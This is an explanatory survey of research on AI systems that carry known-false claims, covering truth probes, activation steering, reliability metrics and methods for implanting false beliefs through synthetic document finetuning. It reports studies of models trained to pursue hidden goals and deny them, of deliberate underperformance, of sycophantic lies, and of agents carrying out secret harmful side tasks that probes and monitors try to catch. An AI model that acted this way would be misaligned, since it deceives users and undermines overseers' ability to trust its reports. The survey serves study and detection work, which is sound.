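# Acting correctly while known-false content persists in AI systems

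## What it means to hold false content and not act on it

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train it on enormous collections of writing, much of which is mistaken, out of date or made up, so it learns false claims along with true ones. Many models now also work as agents that search databases, fill in forms, send messages and run code for users. A false claim that would misinform someone reading a chat can also end up on a form that an agent fills in.

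Models can recognise some of these false claims as false. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, asked models to name, for example, a politician born in New York City, and kept the wrong answers that the same model contradicted when asked separately where the person was born. The three small models they tested retracted such answers unprompted in at most about a quarter of cases. Known-false content is a claim that a model produces or carries even though a test shows that the model registers it as false. The know-act gap is the difference between how often a model recognises an error when tested and how often its ordinary behaviour reflects that recognition. No developer has removed every falsehood from a model, so it matters whether a model can carry a known-false claim without acting on it.

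### Representing, saying and doing

When people say that a model believes something, they may mean that the model represents it (the information is somewhere in its internal state), that the model's output states it, or that the model acts as if it were true.

A hypothetical travel assistant writes "Sydney is the capital of Australia" whenever Australia comes up. When a user asks it to send a visa application to the immigration office in the capital, it correctly addresses the application to Canberra. In the table below, the assistant always produces the false sentence, but the cases differ in whether it recognizes the claim as false, as tested by a question in a separate chat, and whether it acts on the claim.

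| | Acts on the claim | Does not act on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Registers the claim as false | Answers "Canberra" in the separate chat, sends the application to Sydney | Answers "Canberra" in the separate chat, sends the application to Canberra |
| Does not register it as false | Answers "Sydney" every time, sends the application to Sydney | Answers "Sydney" every time, but the form comes with a preprinted Canberra address |

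The assistant that answers "Canberra" and files in Canberra does what we would want from a system that cannot get rid of the false sentence. One that answers "Canberra" but files in Sydney is an example of the know-act gap. An assistant whose application reaches Canberra only because the address was preprinted on the form is right by luck. An evaluator who checked only where applications arrived would pass that assistant, but it would fail the first time it was given a blank form.

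Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, made a similar separation in a setting simple enough to calculate. Their model had to find a key, open a door and reach a goal on a 9-by-9 grid drawn in text. They treated each move as the product of a belief about the current state, a preference among outcomes, and a mechanism that turns the two into an action. Their belief-action gap is

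R = max over a′ of E[g(T(s, a′))] − E[g(T(s, a))]

where a is the move the model made, T(s, a) is the state that this move leads to from state s, g is the value the model seems to place on a state, judging by its choices, and E averages over the states that the model might take itself to be in. R is zero when the move was the best one given the belief, even if the belief was wrong. Letting the model reason in writing before it moved cut the average gap from 0.467 to 0.268, although its position on the grid became harder to read from its internal state. Acting on a belief and having a sharp belief are evidently different achievements. The figures need some caution, since the inferred values predicted only 29% of unseen moves before reasoning and 45% after it, with four moves to choose from. The plainest evidence is anecdotal: in three failures the model correctly reported that a wall blocked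 its chosen direction, and went that way regardless.

### Error, lying and fiction

In a plain error, the assistant has no correct answer underlying the false one. If it gets Australia's capital wrong in this way, no test will reveal the answer "Canberra". Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, describe a model that gets an event wrong because of its training data's cutoff date, and they would not expect any detector to catch the error.

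Calling a claim known-false therefore requires positive evidence. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) defines a knowing falsehood as a statement that the model believes to be false in the context where it makes it, and accepts any of three kinds of evidence for that belief. The context may contain the correct answer, such as an earlier search result that gives Canberra as Australia's capital. The model may stop giving the false answer when the tester removes a pressure, such as a user who insists on Sydney. Or the model may have done well on training tasks that depended on knowing the fact. Evidence in the context is by far the easiest to check, but using it assumes that the model took in that information.

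Lying requires more than making a statement one registers as false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) sets out the traditional definition, on which a liar makes a statement, believes it false, addresses it to another person and intends that person to believe it. The statement need not actually be false. In a story by Sartre, a prisoner misdirects his guards to a cemetery where, unknown to him, his comrade really is hiding, and by this definition he has lied. The travel assistant tells somebody something that it registers as false, but nothing in the example shows an intention to mislead. A habit of producing the sentence would explain it just as well. Smith and colleagues compare such habits to an opossum playing dead, and cite a model that researchers finetuned to answer wrongly whenever the user's name was Alice. They argue that showing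 anything more strategic requires varying the scenario in ways that should change the model's beliefs and checking whether its behaviour changes with them. The question of restraint does not depend on whether the assistant intended to deceive, because the application goes astray in Sydney either way.

Fiction is harder to distinguish from holding false content without acting on it. Actors and novelists knowingly produce falsehoods that nobody should take as true, and language models readily do the same. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) prompted models to speak as historical figures such as Darwin. The models asserted the errors of the period, but internal measures of truth changed little. An assistant helping with a novel in which Sydney is Australia's capital should keep Sydney as the capital in the novel but send the author's visa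 papers to Canberra.

Smith and colleagues conclude that some prompts change what a model believes, not only the role it plays. They gave Google's model Gemini a scenario from an honesty benchmark in which it guarded classified documents beneath the White House. It replied in character, complete with stage directions, and telling it to stop role-playing after scenarios of this sort nearly always brought its own identity back. But when they told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival company's model, they found it very hard to persuade it otherwise. Obedience to instructions alone doesn't seem to explain this, because "Pretend you are Qwen" did not have the same effect. If their conclusion is right, a test in one conversation may put a model in the wrong row of the table for another.

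### Restraint without removal

A developer who wants to remove the Sydney claim changes the model until it no longer produces or carries the claim, and checks whether it ever comes back. If the goal is only that the model not act on the claim, the developer checks where the applications go. Either goal can be met without the other. For example, training might stop the model from stating the claim while the forms are still misaddressed. Removal is also not always desirable, because an assistant needs some representation of the Sydney mistake to correct a user who makes it. Some psychiatric patients similarly recognise their voices as hallucinations and keep hearing them, but do not obey them.

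Restraint can mean acting on the truth, as when the form goes to Canberra. It can also mean abstention, which is declining to answer or act when the answer is doubtful. For example, the assistant could leave the address blank and ask the user.

One correctly addressed form is weak evidence of either. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) splits reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, drawing on aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries. It measures consistency by running each task several times and scoring it (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs. Success in nine runs out of ten gives 0.64, and success in half of them gives zero. An assistant that wrongly sends every form to Sydney scores 1, the maximum, because it fails every time, so the score means little without the success rate.

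Robustness to wording is the success rate on paraphrased requests divided by the success rate on the original requests, capped at 1. "Send this to the capital" and "file this where the federal government sits" should produce the same address. The assistant also has to avoid acting on the false content across different tasks, and some tasks don't test this. Sydney and Canberra keep the same time, so an assistant that treats Sydney as the capital will still schedule a phone call correctly, but it will fail when asked for a hotel near the parliament. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) also recommends varying the formatting and introducing tool failures, and measuring the whole task rather than only its result. Measuring only the result would miss an assistant that files in Canberra after emailing a Sydney address to the user's employer.

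Stakes should be assessed separately, since mailing an original birth certificate to the wrong city is more serious than misdirecting a postcard. Rabanser and colleagues compute safety as one minus the probability of a violation times its expected severity. They keep it out of their overall average because a system that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1% would look fine on average. They also tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability, which is a reason not to assume that restraint improves automatically as models become more capable.

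Predictability is about whether users can judge from a system's confidence when to trust it, and the research repeatedly uses two measures of it. Calibration is the match between stated or computed confidence and the share of answers that are correct. Of the answers a well-calibrated model gives with 80% confidence, 80% are right. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A system can do well on one measure and poorly on the other. For example, an assistant that reports 90% confidence on every form it addresses correctly and 80% on every form it addresses incorrectly has an AUROC of 1 but is poorly calibrated, because all the forms at 80% are wrong.

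### Inside a model

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) briefly describes how a language model works. The model breaks text into words or parts of words and turns each into a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a series of layers. Each layer moves information from earlier words to later ones and adjusts the numbers, and the last layer produces a probability for every possible next word. After "New Orleans is in", the word "Louisiana" should get a high probability. The intermediate numbers, called activations, change with every input, while the weights, which determine how each layer computes, normally stay fixed after training. Finetuning is further training after the main round that adjusts the weights, usually to make the model behave in some desired way.

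A truth probe is a simple classifier that uses a model's activations to separate statements the model treats as true from those it treats as false. To build one, researchers run many statements known to be true or false through the model, record the activations at some layer, and fit a rule that separates the two groups, often just a flat boundary. The probe can end up tracking something other than truth, because uncontroversial truths are almost always widely accepted too. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their own probes may track something like coherence or the likelihood that a statement would appear in writing.

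Activation steering changes activations instead of reading them. Yang and Jia averaged a model's activations after correct answers and after incorrect ones, and took the difference between the two averages. They then added or subtracted a multiple of that difference at the last word of a new answer. The models took back their answers more than 70% of the time when steered towards "incorrect", and almost never when steered the other way. A probe can show only that information is present, but steering gives some evidence that the model uses it.

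### Two ways to attribute a belief

Philosophers have two broad accounts of belief. Representationalists hold that to believe something is to have a representation of it stored in the mind and ready for use. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), Kai reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites, forgets about it for days, then remembers it while watching a video about molluscs. Dispositionalists look to the pattern of what someone does and would do. Their example is Rudolfo, an alien who settles in the United States, practises tax law and follows football. It seems natural to say that Rudolfo has beliefs about filing deadlines, even if we have no idea what is in his head. *AI Wellbeing (2025)* examines theories of both kinds and finds that almost all of them allow language agents to have beliefs.

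In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) used the behavioural view to measure belief. They asked models 16 differently framed questions about each of 500 cases in three domains, one of which was deciding whether to test a patient for kidney disease. Some questions asked for a probability, and others for a decision or a bet. They then tested whether a single inferred number per case, the model's "degree of belief", predicted answers they had held back. For the most capable models, it ranked those answers correctly in roughly 80 to 95% of comparisons. Weaker models did much worse, and often required more certainty when the same choice was framed as a bet. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) add a requirement directly relevant to restraint, that a reported belief should guide action, so that choices shift systematically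 as the belief changes. They also found that models' medical decisions contained information about the diagnosis that the reported probabilities left out, though the discrepancy was small in the strongest models.

The behavioural view has long had difficulty with beliefs that people do not act on. A Muscovite in 1937 who thought Stalin's purges wrong had good reason to behave as if he did not. A dispositionalist can reply that he would have spoken up in a freer country, but for a model it is often unclear which hypothetical circumstances would reveal its belief, because so little is known about what, if anything, it wants. Smith and colleagues add that in pure conversation there is no clear line between a model's speech and its actions, so when it says two incompatible things, neither is a better candidate for its real belief. The travel assistant is an easier case because it fills in forms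 as well as chatting.

It is also unclear whether the belief would belong to the model in general or to the copy of it in a particular conversation. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, and about half the variation in the models' probability estimates depended on the reasoning that preceded each estimate. Evidence about a model in general is therefore only partial evidence about any one copy.

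Herrmann and Levinstein prefer to examine a model's internal representations, because its behaviour is limited and its activations can be inspected. They count a representation as belief-like to the degree that it meets four conditions. It should be accurate where the model ought to know the answer, coherent across negations and rephrasings, and uniform across subjects, and the model should use it in deciding what to output. To illustrate use, they describe a model advising someone who is about to go out in the rain. If researchers push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity and the model starts recommending a newspaper instead, the representation was influencing its output.

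That last condition matters most for known-false content. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) could separate dangerous medical cases from harmless ones almost perfectly by probing a model, but the model's own answers flagged fewer than half of the dangerous cases. Steering corrected only a minority of the cases it missed. If a belief has to be used, the information their probe read hardly counts as one. This is why the table uses the phrase "registering a claim as false", which requires only a named test and its result. Different tests may still give different results. The models that Yang and Jia studied could tell that their answers were wrong when asked separately, but their activations barely distinguished wrong answers from right ones at the moment of answering.

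## Detecting from the inside that a model registers a claim as false

Suppose the travel assistant has just written that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Researchers can test whether it registers the sentence as false by asking it, reading the probabilities it assigns to possible replies, or fitting a truth probe to its activations.

### Asking the model to grade its answers

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, had models with up to 52 billion weights answer questions and then grade their own answers. The grading prompt repeated the question, presented the model's answer as a "proposed answer" and offered the options (A) True and (B) False. P(True) is the probability the model gave to (A). With the largest models, answers with a P(True) above 50% were far more likely to be correct than answers in general. An answer that a model gives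 and then assigns a low P(True) is known-false content.

The grades depended heavily on the prompt. Without worked examples, P(True) was usually close to 50% and poorly calibrated, but with twenty examples it became reasonably well calibrated. Showing the model five of its answers to a question before it graded one of them also helped, though less for long answers such as computer programs. For models of every size, small models' answers were easier to grade than large models' answers. A model's own mistakes may be especially hard for it to grade, since they are likely to seem plausible to it.

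Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they knew the answer. A model answered each trivia question 30 times. If 20 of the answers were correct, the researchers labelled the question "I know" 20 times and "I don't know" 10 times, and trained an extra output of the model to predict the labels. On new trivia questions, the prediction had an AUROC of 0.864. On a story-completion task outside its training, the AUROC was only 0.606 and the estimates were much too low, until the researchers added that task to the training. The prediction also responded to information in the prompt. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, it rose from 18% to 78% when the prompt included an encyclopedia article on the Idaho hall of fame. But the prediction is about the question as a whole, so it can't show whether a model registers a particular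 answer as false.

### Reading the output probabilities

A low probability doesn't reliably show that a model registers a sentence as false, because probability also depends on the sentence's length and on how common its words are (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023, *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*). Negation makes probability even less reliable. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, found that after "The city of Paris is not in", a large Llama 2 model gave "France" a higher probability than any other country. Among their negated statements about cities, the true ones tended to be less probable than the false ones (a correlation of −0.63).

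A better method is to ask the model a yes-or-no question and subtract its score for "no" from its score for "yes". The model answers yes whenever this difference, called the margin, is above zero. Suppose the travel assistant's margin is 5 for "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?" and 3 for the same question about Sydney. It will say yes to both, but its margin is still higher for the true claim.

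### Training a probe

Azaria and Mitchell used tables of facts to write 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics. From the row for hydrogen they wrote the true sentence "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1", and they made a false version using the number 34 from another row. They then trained a probe, a small neural network, on the activations of two small models. They always trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it could not rely on what true sentences about a particular topic look like. At the best layer, its accuracy averaged 71% on one model and 83% on the other, where guessing gives 50%. When they instead put a few labelled examples in a prompt and asked the first model directly whether sentences were true, its accuracy was about 54%.

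Most later probes are linear, which means that they compute

p(x) = σ(θ · x + b)

Here x is the list of activations at one layer (4,096 numbers in the models that Azaria and Mitchell used) and θ is an equally long list that the researchers fit to the data. The probe multiplies the two lists entry by entry, sums the products and adds a constant b. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the total into a number between 0 and 1, and the probe classifies the statement as true if that number is above 0.5. Marks and Tegmark set θ to the average activations for true statements minus the average for false ones. If there were only two activations, and they averaged (3, 1) for true statements and (1, 1) for false ones, θ would be (2, 0) and the second activation would not affect the result.

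Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, fitted a probe without telling it which statements were true. They completed each question once with "yes" and once with "no", and looked for the θ and b that made the following quantity as small as possible:

[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min{p(yes), p(no)}²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second prevents the probe from satisfying the first by giving 0.5 to everything. Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, the probe was right 71.2% of the time, against 67.2% for the models' own answers. The researchers then opened the prompt with wrongly answered questions to induce more mistakes. One model's accuracy dropped from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy on that model stayed above 80%. The change mostly didn't affect the other models'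 answers, so they provided little evidence on whether a probe stays accurate when a model's output is wrong.

Marks and Tegmark trained probes only on "larger than" and "smaller than" comparisons of numbers, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four." In their two larger models, these probes labelled statements about Spanish vocabulary as true or false with more than 95% accuracy. Probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on statements where the truth was improbable, so the truth probes were detecting more than likelihood.

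Marks and Tegmark also shifted the model's activations along θ while it labelled the vocabulary statements. On their scale, 0 means the shift had no effect, and 1 means the model labelled false statements true as confidently as it did true ones. In the 13-billion-weight model, the difference between the average activations for true and false statements, calculated from statements about cities and their negations, gave a direction that scored 0.85. Logistic regression, a standard way to fit θ, gave a probe that was about as accurate but scored only 0.33. A probe's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether the model uses what the probe has found. Shifting activations is also an imperfect test, because a direction fitted to likely and unlikely text scored 0.70, and Marks and Tegmark could not explain why.

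*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) suggests that models trained to predict text learn to track truth because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, so telling true from false helps to predict what comes next. In the paper, a tiny one-layer model trained on data with this pattern first memorised individual facts and only later came to separate true from false. If larger models do so for the same reason, registering a falsehood helps them predict the text after it and need not stop them from writing it. Azaria and Mitchell describe how a model can end up writing a statement it registers as false because it writes one word at a time. After the words "Pluto is the smallest", GPT-4 continued with "dwarf planet in our solar system", which is false, because few true endings were left.

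### What a probe can mistake for truth

A probe may succeed because of the wording of its test statements. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checks for this by fitting a classifier to the words alone. On the transfer from number comparisons to Spanish vocabulary, this classifier scored 0.49, while Marks and Tegmark's probes scored 0.97, so wording cannot explain the probes' success. Transfer from "larger than" to "smaller than" went much worse. The wording classifier got every statement wrong, presumably because any rule about which number comes first has to be reversed. The probe on the 13-billion-weight model was right 7% of the time, and the one on the 70-billion-weight model was right 55% of the time.

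Negation can reverse a probe in the same way, depending on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple statements were nearly perfect from the fourth layer onwards. When the researchers added "not" to the statements, the probes at layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to zero, so they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. Probes in the middle layers worked on both kinds of statement. Testing an early-layer probe only on statements without "not" would miss this reversal.

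*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) points out that if a model follows its instructions in every training example, a probe cannot learn to distinguish the truth from the answer the instructions prescribe. The probe may then fail on new cases, even though a better-trained probe could still read the truth from the activations.

For known-false content, the most worrying failure involves sycophantic lies, which are falsehoods a model tells to please its user. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes trained on any of five kinds of truth transferred well to the other four in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, but missed sycophantic lies. Training on every kind of example together fixed this. The probes also transferred better in models that had not yet been trained as chat assistants, so chat training seems to move sycophantic lies away from other falsehoods in the model's activations.

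### Finding knowing falsehoods

Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes to detect knowing falsehoods, using cases where the transcript or common knowledge gives evidence that the model believes its statement is false. They collected 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, half of them containing a falsehood. In many, the user follows an honest or dishonest answer with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" The reply "Yes" is then true in some transcripts and false in others, so a probe can't classify the reply from the word alone. Their simplest probe averages linear probes from several layers. The most elaborate is a small neural network that takes input from six layers across the last user message and reply.

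They tested the probes on agents secretly instructed to carry out a harmful side task. After each action, they inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the replies "Yes" and "No". On two sets of tasks, the best probes identified the actions that served the side task with AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the strongest monitors that read only the agents' visible actions. The probes' lead was clearer at low false-alarm rates. With one large model and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best probe caught at least 25 percentage points more of the harmful actions than a monitor built on another strong model, Kimi K3.

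A careful reader of those transcripts could in principle have caught the same actions, but Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested falsehoods that no reader could identify from the text. They took eight versions of a 27-billion-parameter model, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it, and had them deny goals that they did or did not have. The same denial was therefore false from one version and true from another. The probe's AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight versions. However, this elaborate probe did no better than simply asking "Did you respond truthfully?" and comparing the model's probabilities of admitting and denying the lie. The median AUROC was 0.913 for the simpler method and 0.908 for the probe.

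One of the eight versions recommended a fictional cloud provider to business customers and behaved normally with free users. At a setting that wrongly flagged 2% of honest denials, the probe caught 94% of this version's false denials to business customers but only 2% of the same denials to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the character the model adopts with free users may not "believe" that it has the goal. If so, the probe's results for free users were correct, but an auditor who tested the model only as a free user would still have cleared it.

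### Playing a part

Sturgeon and colleagues looked for the same kind of change when models play historical figures. They fitted probes to Marks and Tegmark's statements and applied them to errors from the figures' eras, such as Darwin's likely belief that light waves travel through the "luminiferous aether". They scaled the probe scores so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. They then presented each error as the model's own statement and challenged the model on it ("Are you sure? Many experts disagree."), a test that other researchers had devised for implanted beliefs. They also asked questions whose answers depended on the error. The results below are for a Llama model with 70 billion weights.

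| Training | Shift towards "true" | Errors defended when challenged | Errors used in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 questions and answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Finetuning on answers in character changed what the model said far more than it changed the probe's reading. The finetuned models also defended 65% of statements that were true and accepted in the period, so they did not give in to every challenge. Open Character Training also trains the model on a written description of the character's outlook and on self-descriptions in the character's voice. Emergent misalignment is a side effect in which training on narrow harmful material, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly across many subjects. The shift in the last row is for falsehoods that deny or endorse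 historical atrocities, while the other two figures cover a wider range of statements.

The two heavier kinds of training produced similar rates of defence but different probe readings, so an evaluator who relied on behaviour alone could not have told them apart. Probe scores also need careful interpretation. After the training in character, the errors scored 0.43 on the scale, well above the average false statement, because they are plausible and the probe was trained on blatant falsehoods. Emergent misalignment also rotated the truth direction, so the researchers fitted a new probe to each finetuned model. Within a given character, a statement's probe score only weakly predicted whether the model would defend it (a correlation of 0.21).

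### Is the knowledge really hidden?

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) found that a probe can succeed where a model's answers fail without the model concealing what it knows. They gave a very small model logical premises and a conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the rest each contained a single change of meaning, such as an added negation. The model answered yes every time. A linear probe, tested on logical structures it had not trained on, separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964.

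Without any probe, the model's own yes-no margin distinguished valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.887. As in the example of Canberra and Sydney, valid conclusions usually had higher margins, but every margin was above zero, by 4.6 standard deviations on average. Subtracting one constant from all the margins raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt raised accuracy by about as much, mainly because they brought the margins back to around zero. In larger models the problem nearly disappeared.

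| Model size (weights) | Accuracy when limited to yes or no | AUROC of the margin | AUROC of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 50.0% | 0.887 | 0.964 |
| 4 billion | 92.3% | 0.979 | 0.989 |
| 8 billion | 94.3% | 0.980 | 0.989 |

A small part of the claim about hidden knowledge still holds. In the larger models, the probe's lead over the margin is tiny but statistically distinguishable from zero, and on the 82 conclusions that the 4-billion-weight model misjudged, the probe was right 63% of the time. The small model was also reasoning from the premises. A probe that read its activations without the premises still reached 0.817, because many invalid conclusions sounded implausible. But when the invalid conclusion used the same words as the valid one with the roles exchanged, that figure fell to 0.592, while the probe with the premises still reached 0.915.

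Villuri and colleagues recommend comparing the probe with the margin before deciding what is wrong. If both rank the claims well and the answers are still bad, the threshold is wrong and can be corrected with a constant. If the probe ranks them well but the margin is at chance, that would mean the information never reaches the output, and recovering it would require access to the activations. If neither ranks them well, there is probably nothing to recover. They found roughly this when they asked the small model where an ant would end up after four to six moves on a grid.

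They used artificial problems and models of at most 8 billion weights. Hollinsworth and colleagues' results allow a rough check on larger models. Simple questioning worked as well as the probe on hidden goals, as this explanation would predict. It was worse than the best probes at catching harmful actions by agents when false alarms had to be rare, so the activations did add something beyond questioning in that setting. Villuri and colleagues also warn about tests in which the model writes its own conclusions, because ten visible features of the text, such as its length and completeness, predicted errors in those tests at least as well as the probes did.

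### Recall or truth?

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model's internal states mainly reflect whether it is recalling something about the subject of a claim, rather than whether the claim is true. A model that strongly associates Barack Obama with Chicago may wrongly write that he was born there, using that association in much the same way as when it correctly writes that he lived there. For an obscure name such as Brenda Johnston, the model has nothing to recall, so it guesses, and its internal states look different.

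Researchers had two models of 7 and 8 billion weights complete 12,293 factual sentences. For each wrong answer, they blocked information from the subject's name from reaching the point where the model answers, and measured how much its predictions changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they counted the error as an associated one, such as saying Obama was born in Chicago. They counted the other errors as guesses. On the Llama model, the best probe separated guesses from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.93, but associated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of only 0.69. Similarly, after being trained to refuse, the model refused 82% of new questions on which it would have guessed, but only 33% of those that led to associated errors. Associated errors were also most common on the subjects people are most likely to ask about. They made up 14% of answers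 about the subjects with the most-visited Wikipedia pages and 1% of answers about those with the least visited.

The Sydney error is probably of this kind, since Sydney and Australia often appear together. A probe that reads the assistant's activations just before it names the capital is therefore a doubtful safeguard. But recall can't explain everything that truth probes do. "Paris is not in France" is false even though it joins two closely associated names, and good probes in the middle layers label such sentences correctly. Those probes read the activations at the end of the statement, after the model has processed the whole claim.

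Cheang and colleagues also did not ask the models afterwards whether their answers were right. Some of the associated errors may be plain mistakes, while others may be like those Yang and Jia studied, which models recognised when asked separately but barely registered while answering. For errors of the second kind, it would make sense to run the probe on the finished claim before the assistant acts on it.

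### Knowing facts and knowing one's own conduct

A model that registers the Sydney sentence as false might still be unable to predict whether it would ever put Sydney on a form. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked 12 models to predict how often they would do things such as lie under pressure or break rules, then compared the predictions with the models' behaviour in nine evaluations. One evaluation measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, separately for each academic subject.

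When the models had only a description of the situation, the correlation between their predictions and their behaviour averaged 0.04. Showing them the exact test questions raised it to 0.24. But predictions of what "capable AI agents in general" would do correlated with a model's behaviour at 0.28, and the average of the other models' predictions about themselves at 0.35. So the models mostly had a general idea of how AI assistants behave. They did rate themselves more favourably than AI agents in general, estimating harmful behaviour 0.15 lower on a scale from 0 to 1. One Llama model wrongly predicted that it would never give in to an objection in any subject. The largest models did not predict their behaviour detectably better, although the uncertainty was too wide to rule out a small improvement.

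This may seem to conflict with Kadavath and colleagues' success in training models to predict whether they could answer a question. Part of that success came from judging how hard a question is for anyone. When they compared two models with different training data, each was only somewhat better at predicting its own results than the other's. Blandfort and Pawar also suggest that a model can represent whether it can answer a question while processing that question, but that no single conversation includes a representation of how often the model gives in across hundreds of them. They also finetuned models on records of the models' own behaviour. This improved predictions of the recorded behaviour but also changed the behaviour, so the models were partly describing how they had behaved before the finetuning.

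Models seem to register their own conduct better when the conversation already contains an example of it. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe largely missed one of the eight hidden goals, underperforming at mathematics, with an AUROC of 0.63. The figure rose to 0.93 when the conversation already showed the model underperforming. The travel assistant may likewise register an addressing error more reliably just after filling in a form than before.

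## False beliefs planted by training, and whether a model can set them aside

When a model gets Australia's capital wrong, researchers have to work out whether it ever had the right answer. They can avoid this problem by using an implanted belief, a false claim that they put into a model by prompting, editing or training. They can question the original model to find out what it answered before, then ask the altered model to set the claim aside and see whether it does.

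### Three ways to implant a belief

The simplest way to plant a false belief is prompting, or putting the claim in the text the model reads before a conversation starts. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) had Claude, a model made by Anthropic, write 20 prompts for each false claim, making them as convincing as possible, and kept the one that worked best. Prompting doesn't change the model's weights, so the model keeps whatever it knew before.

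Researchers can also edit the weights directly. Editing methods look for the weights that connect a subject to a fact about it and change only those, for example so that the model gives 450°F instead of 350°F as the best temperature for baking a cake. Slocum and colleagues used one such method, AlphaEdit. These methods are designed for short statements, so the researchers had to break longer stories into single sentences and make a separate edit for each.

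The third way is synthetic document finetuning, which is further training on generated documents written as though a chosen claim were true. Slocum and colleagues did it in four steps:

1. They described, in several paragraphs, a world in which the claim is true, including background and consequences. If gravity followed a different law, for example, the description might have to explain why a year is still the same length.
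2. A language model listed kinds of documents that might mention the claim, such as textbooks and news articles, then thought of specific documents of each kind, wrote them and revised them. This produced 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens (words or parts of words) each.
3. The researchers put a short marker in front of every document and mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without these precautions, the model tended to bring up the claim in answers to unrelated questions.
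4. They trained the model to predict the text of the mixture, but not the markers.

Generating the documents cost about $80 per claim. Models trained instead on 40,000 paraphrases of a single description answered direct questions about the claim much as models trained on the varied documents did, but they were much less likely to use the claim in related tasks.

### Measuring the depth of a belief

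Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in a Llama model with 70 billion weights. They sorted the claims into four classes by how plausible the model was likely to find them.

| Class | Example of an implanted claim | What the model had learned before |
|---|---|---|
| After the training cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Nothing that contradicts it |
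| Before the training cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Reports of the real event |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge that conflicts with it on inspection |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law | Basic science that plainly conflicts with it |

Only the last three classes can test whether a model sets aside something it knows to be false. A model that believes the Indonesian claim is simply mistaken, because it never learned what really happened.

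Belief depth is the degree to which an implanted claim behaves like something the model learned in its original training. Slocum and colleagues measured it in three ways. The first, generality, is whether the model uses the claim in tasks that depend on it only indirectly. For example, a model taught that baking needs a hotter oven might apply that claim when writing oven software or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. The second, robustness, is whether the claim survives scrutiny and argument. The third is whether the model's activations for the claim resemble its activations for true statements.

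Prompting and document training both did well on generality, except that models used egregious claims less in practical tasks. One implanted claim was that traders unconsciously place orders at prices related to the Fibonacci sequence. When a user asked whether a finance degree should include more psychology, the prompted and trained models both recommended it and cited the invented research. The edited model answered sensibly without mentioning Fibonacci, and editing generally failed on generality. An evaluator who looked only at everyday tasks would have had trouble telling the prompted model from the trained one.

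### Telling the model that it learned something false

To test robustness, Slocum and colleagues told the models, "You were just finetuned on something false," and instructed them to use common sense and first principles to answer "according to what you actually believe, not what you were taught".

One of the claims was that Kansas voters had narrowly approved a constitutional amendment removing abortion protections in August 2022, when in fact they rejected it. Under this instruction, the prompted and edited models both correctly replied that the amendment had been defeated. The model trained on documents still answered that it had passed by 52% to 48%, and added details from the invented story. Across the claims, belief fell substantially in prompted models and only slightly in trained ones, although the trained models held some egregious claims less firmly.

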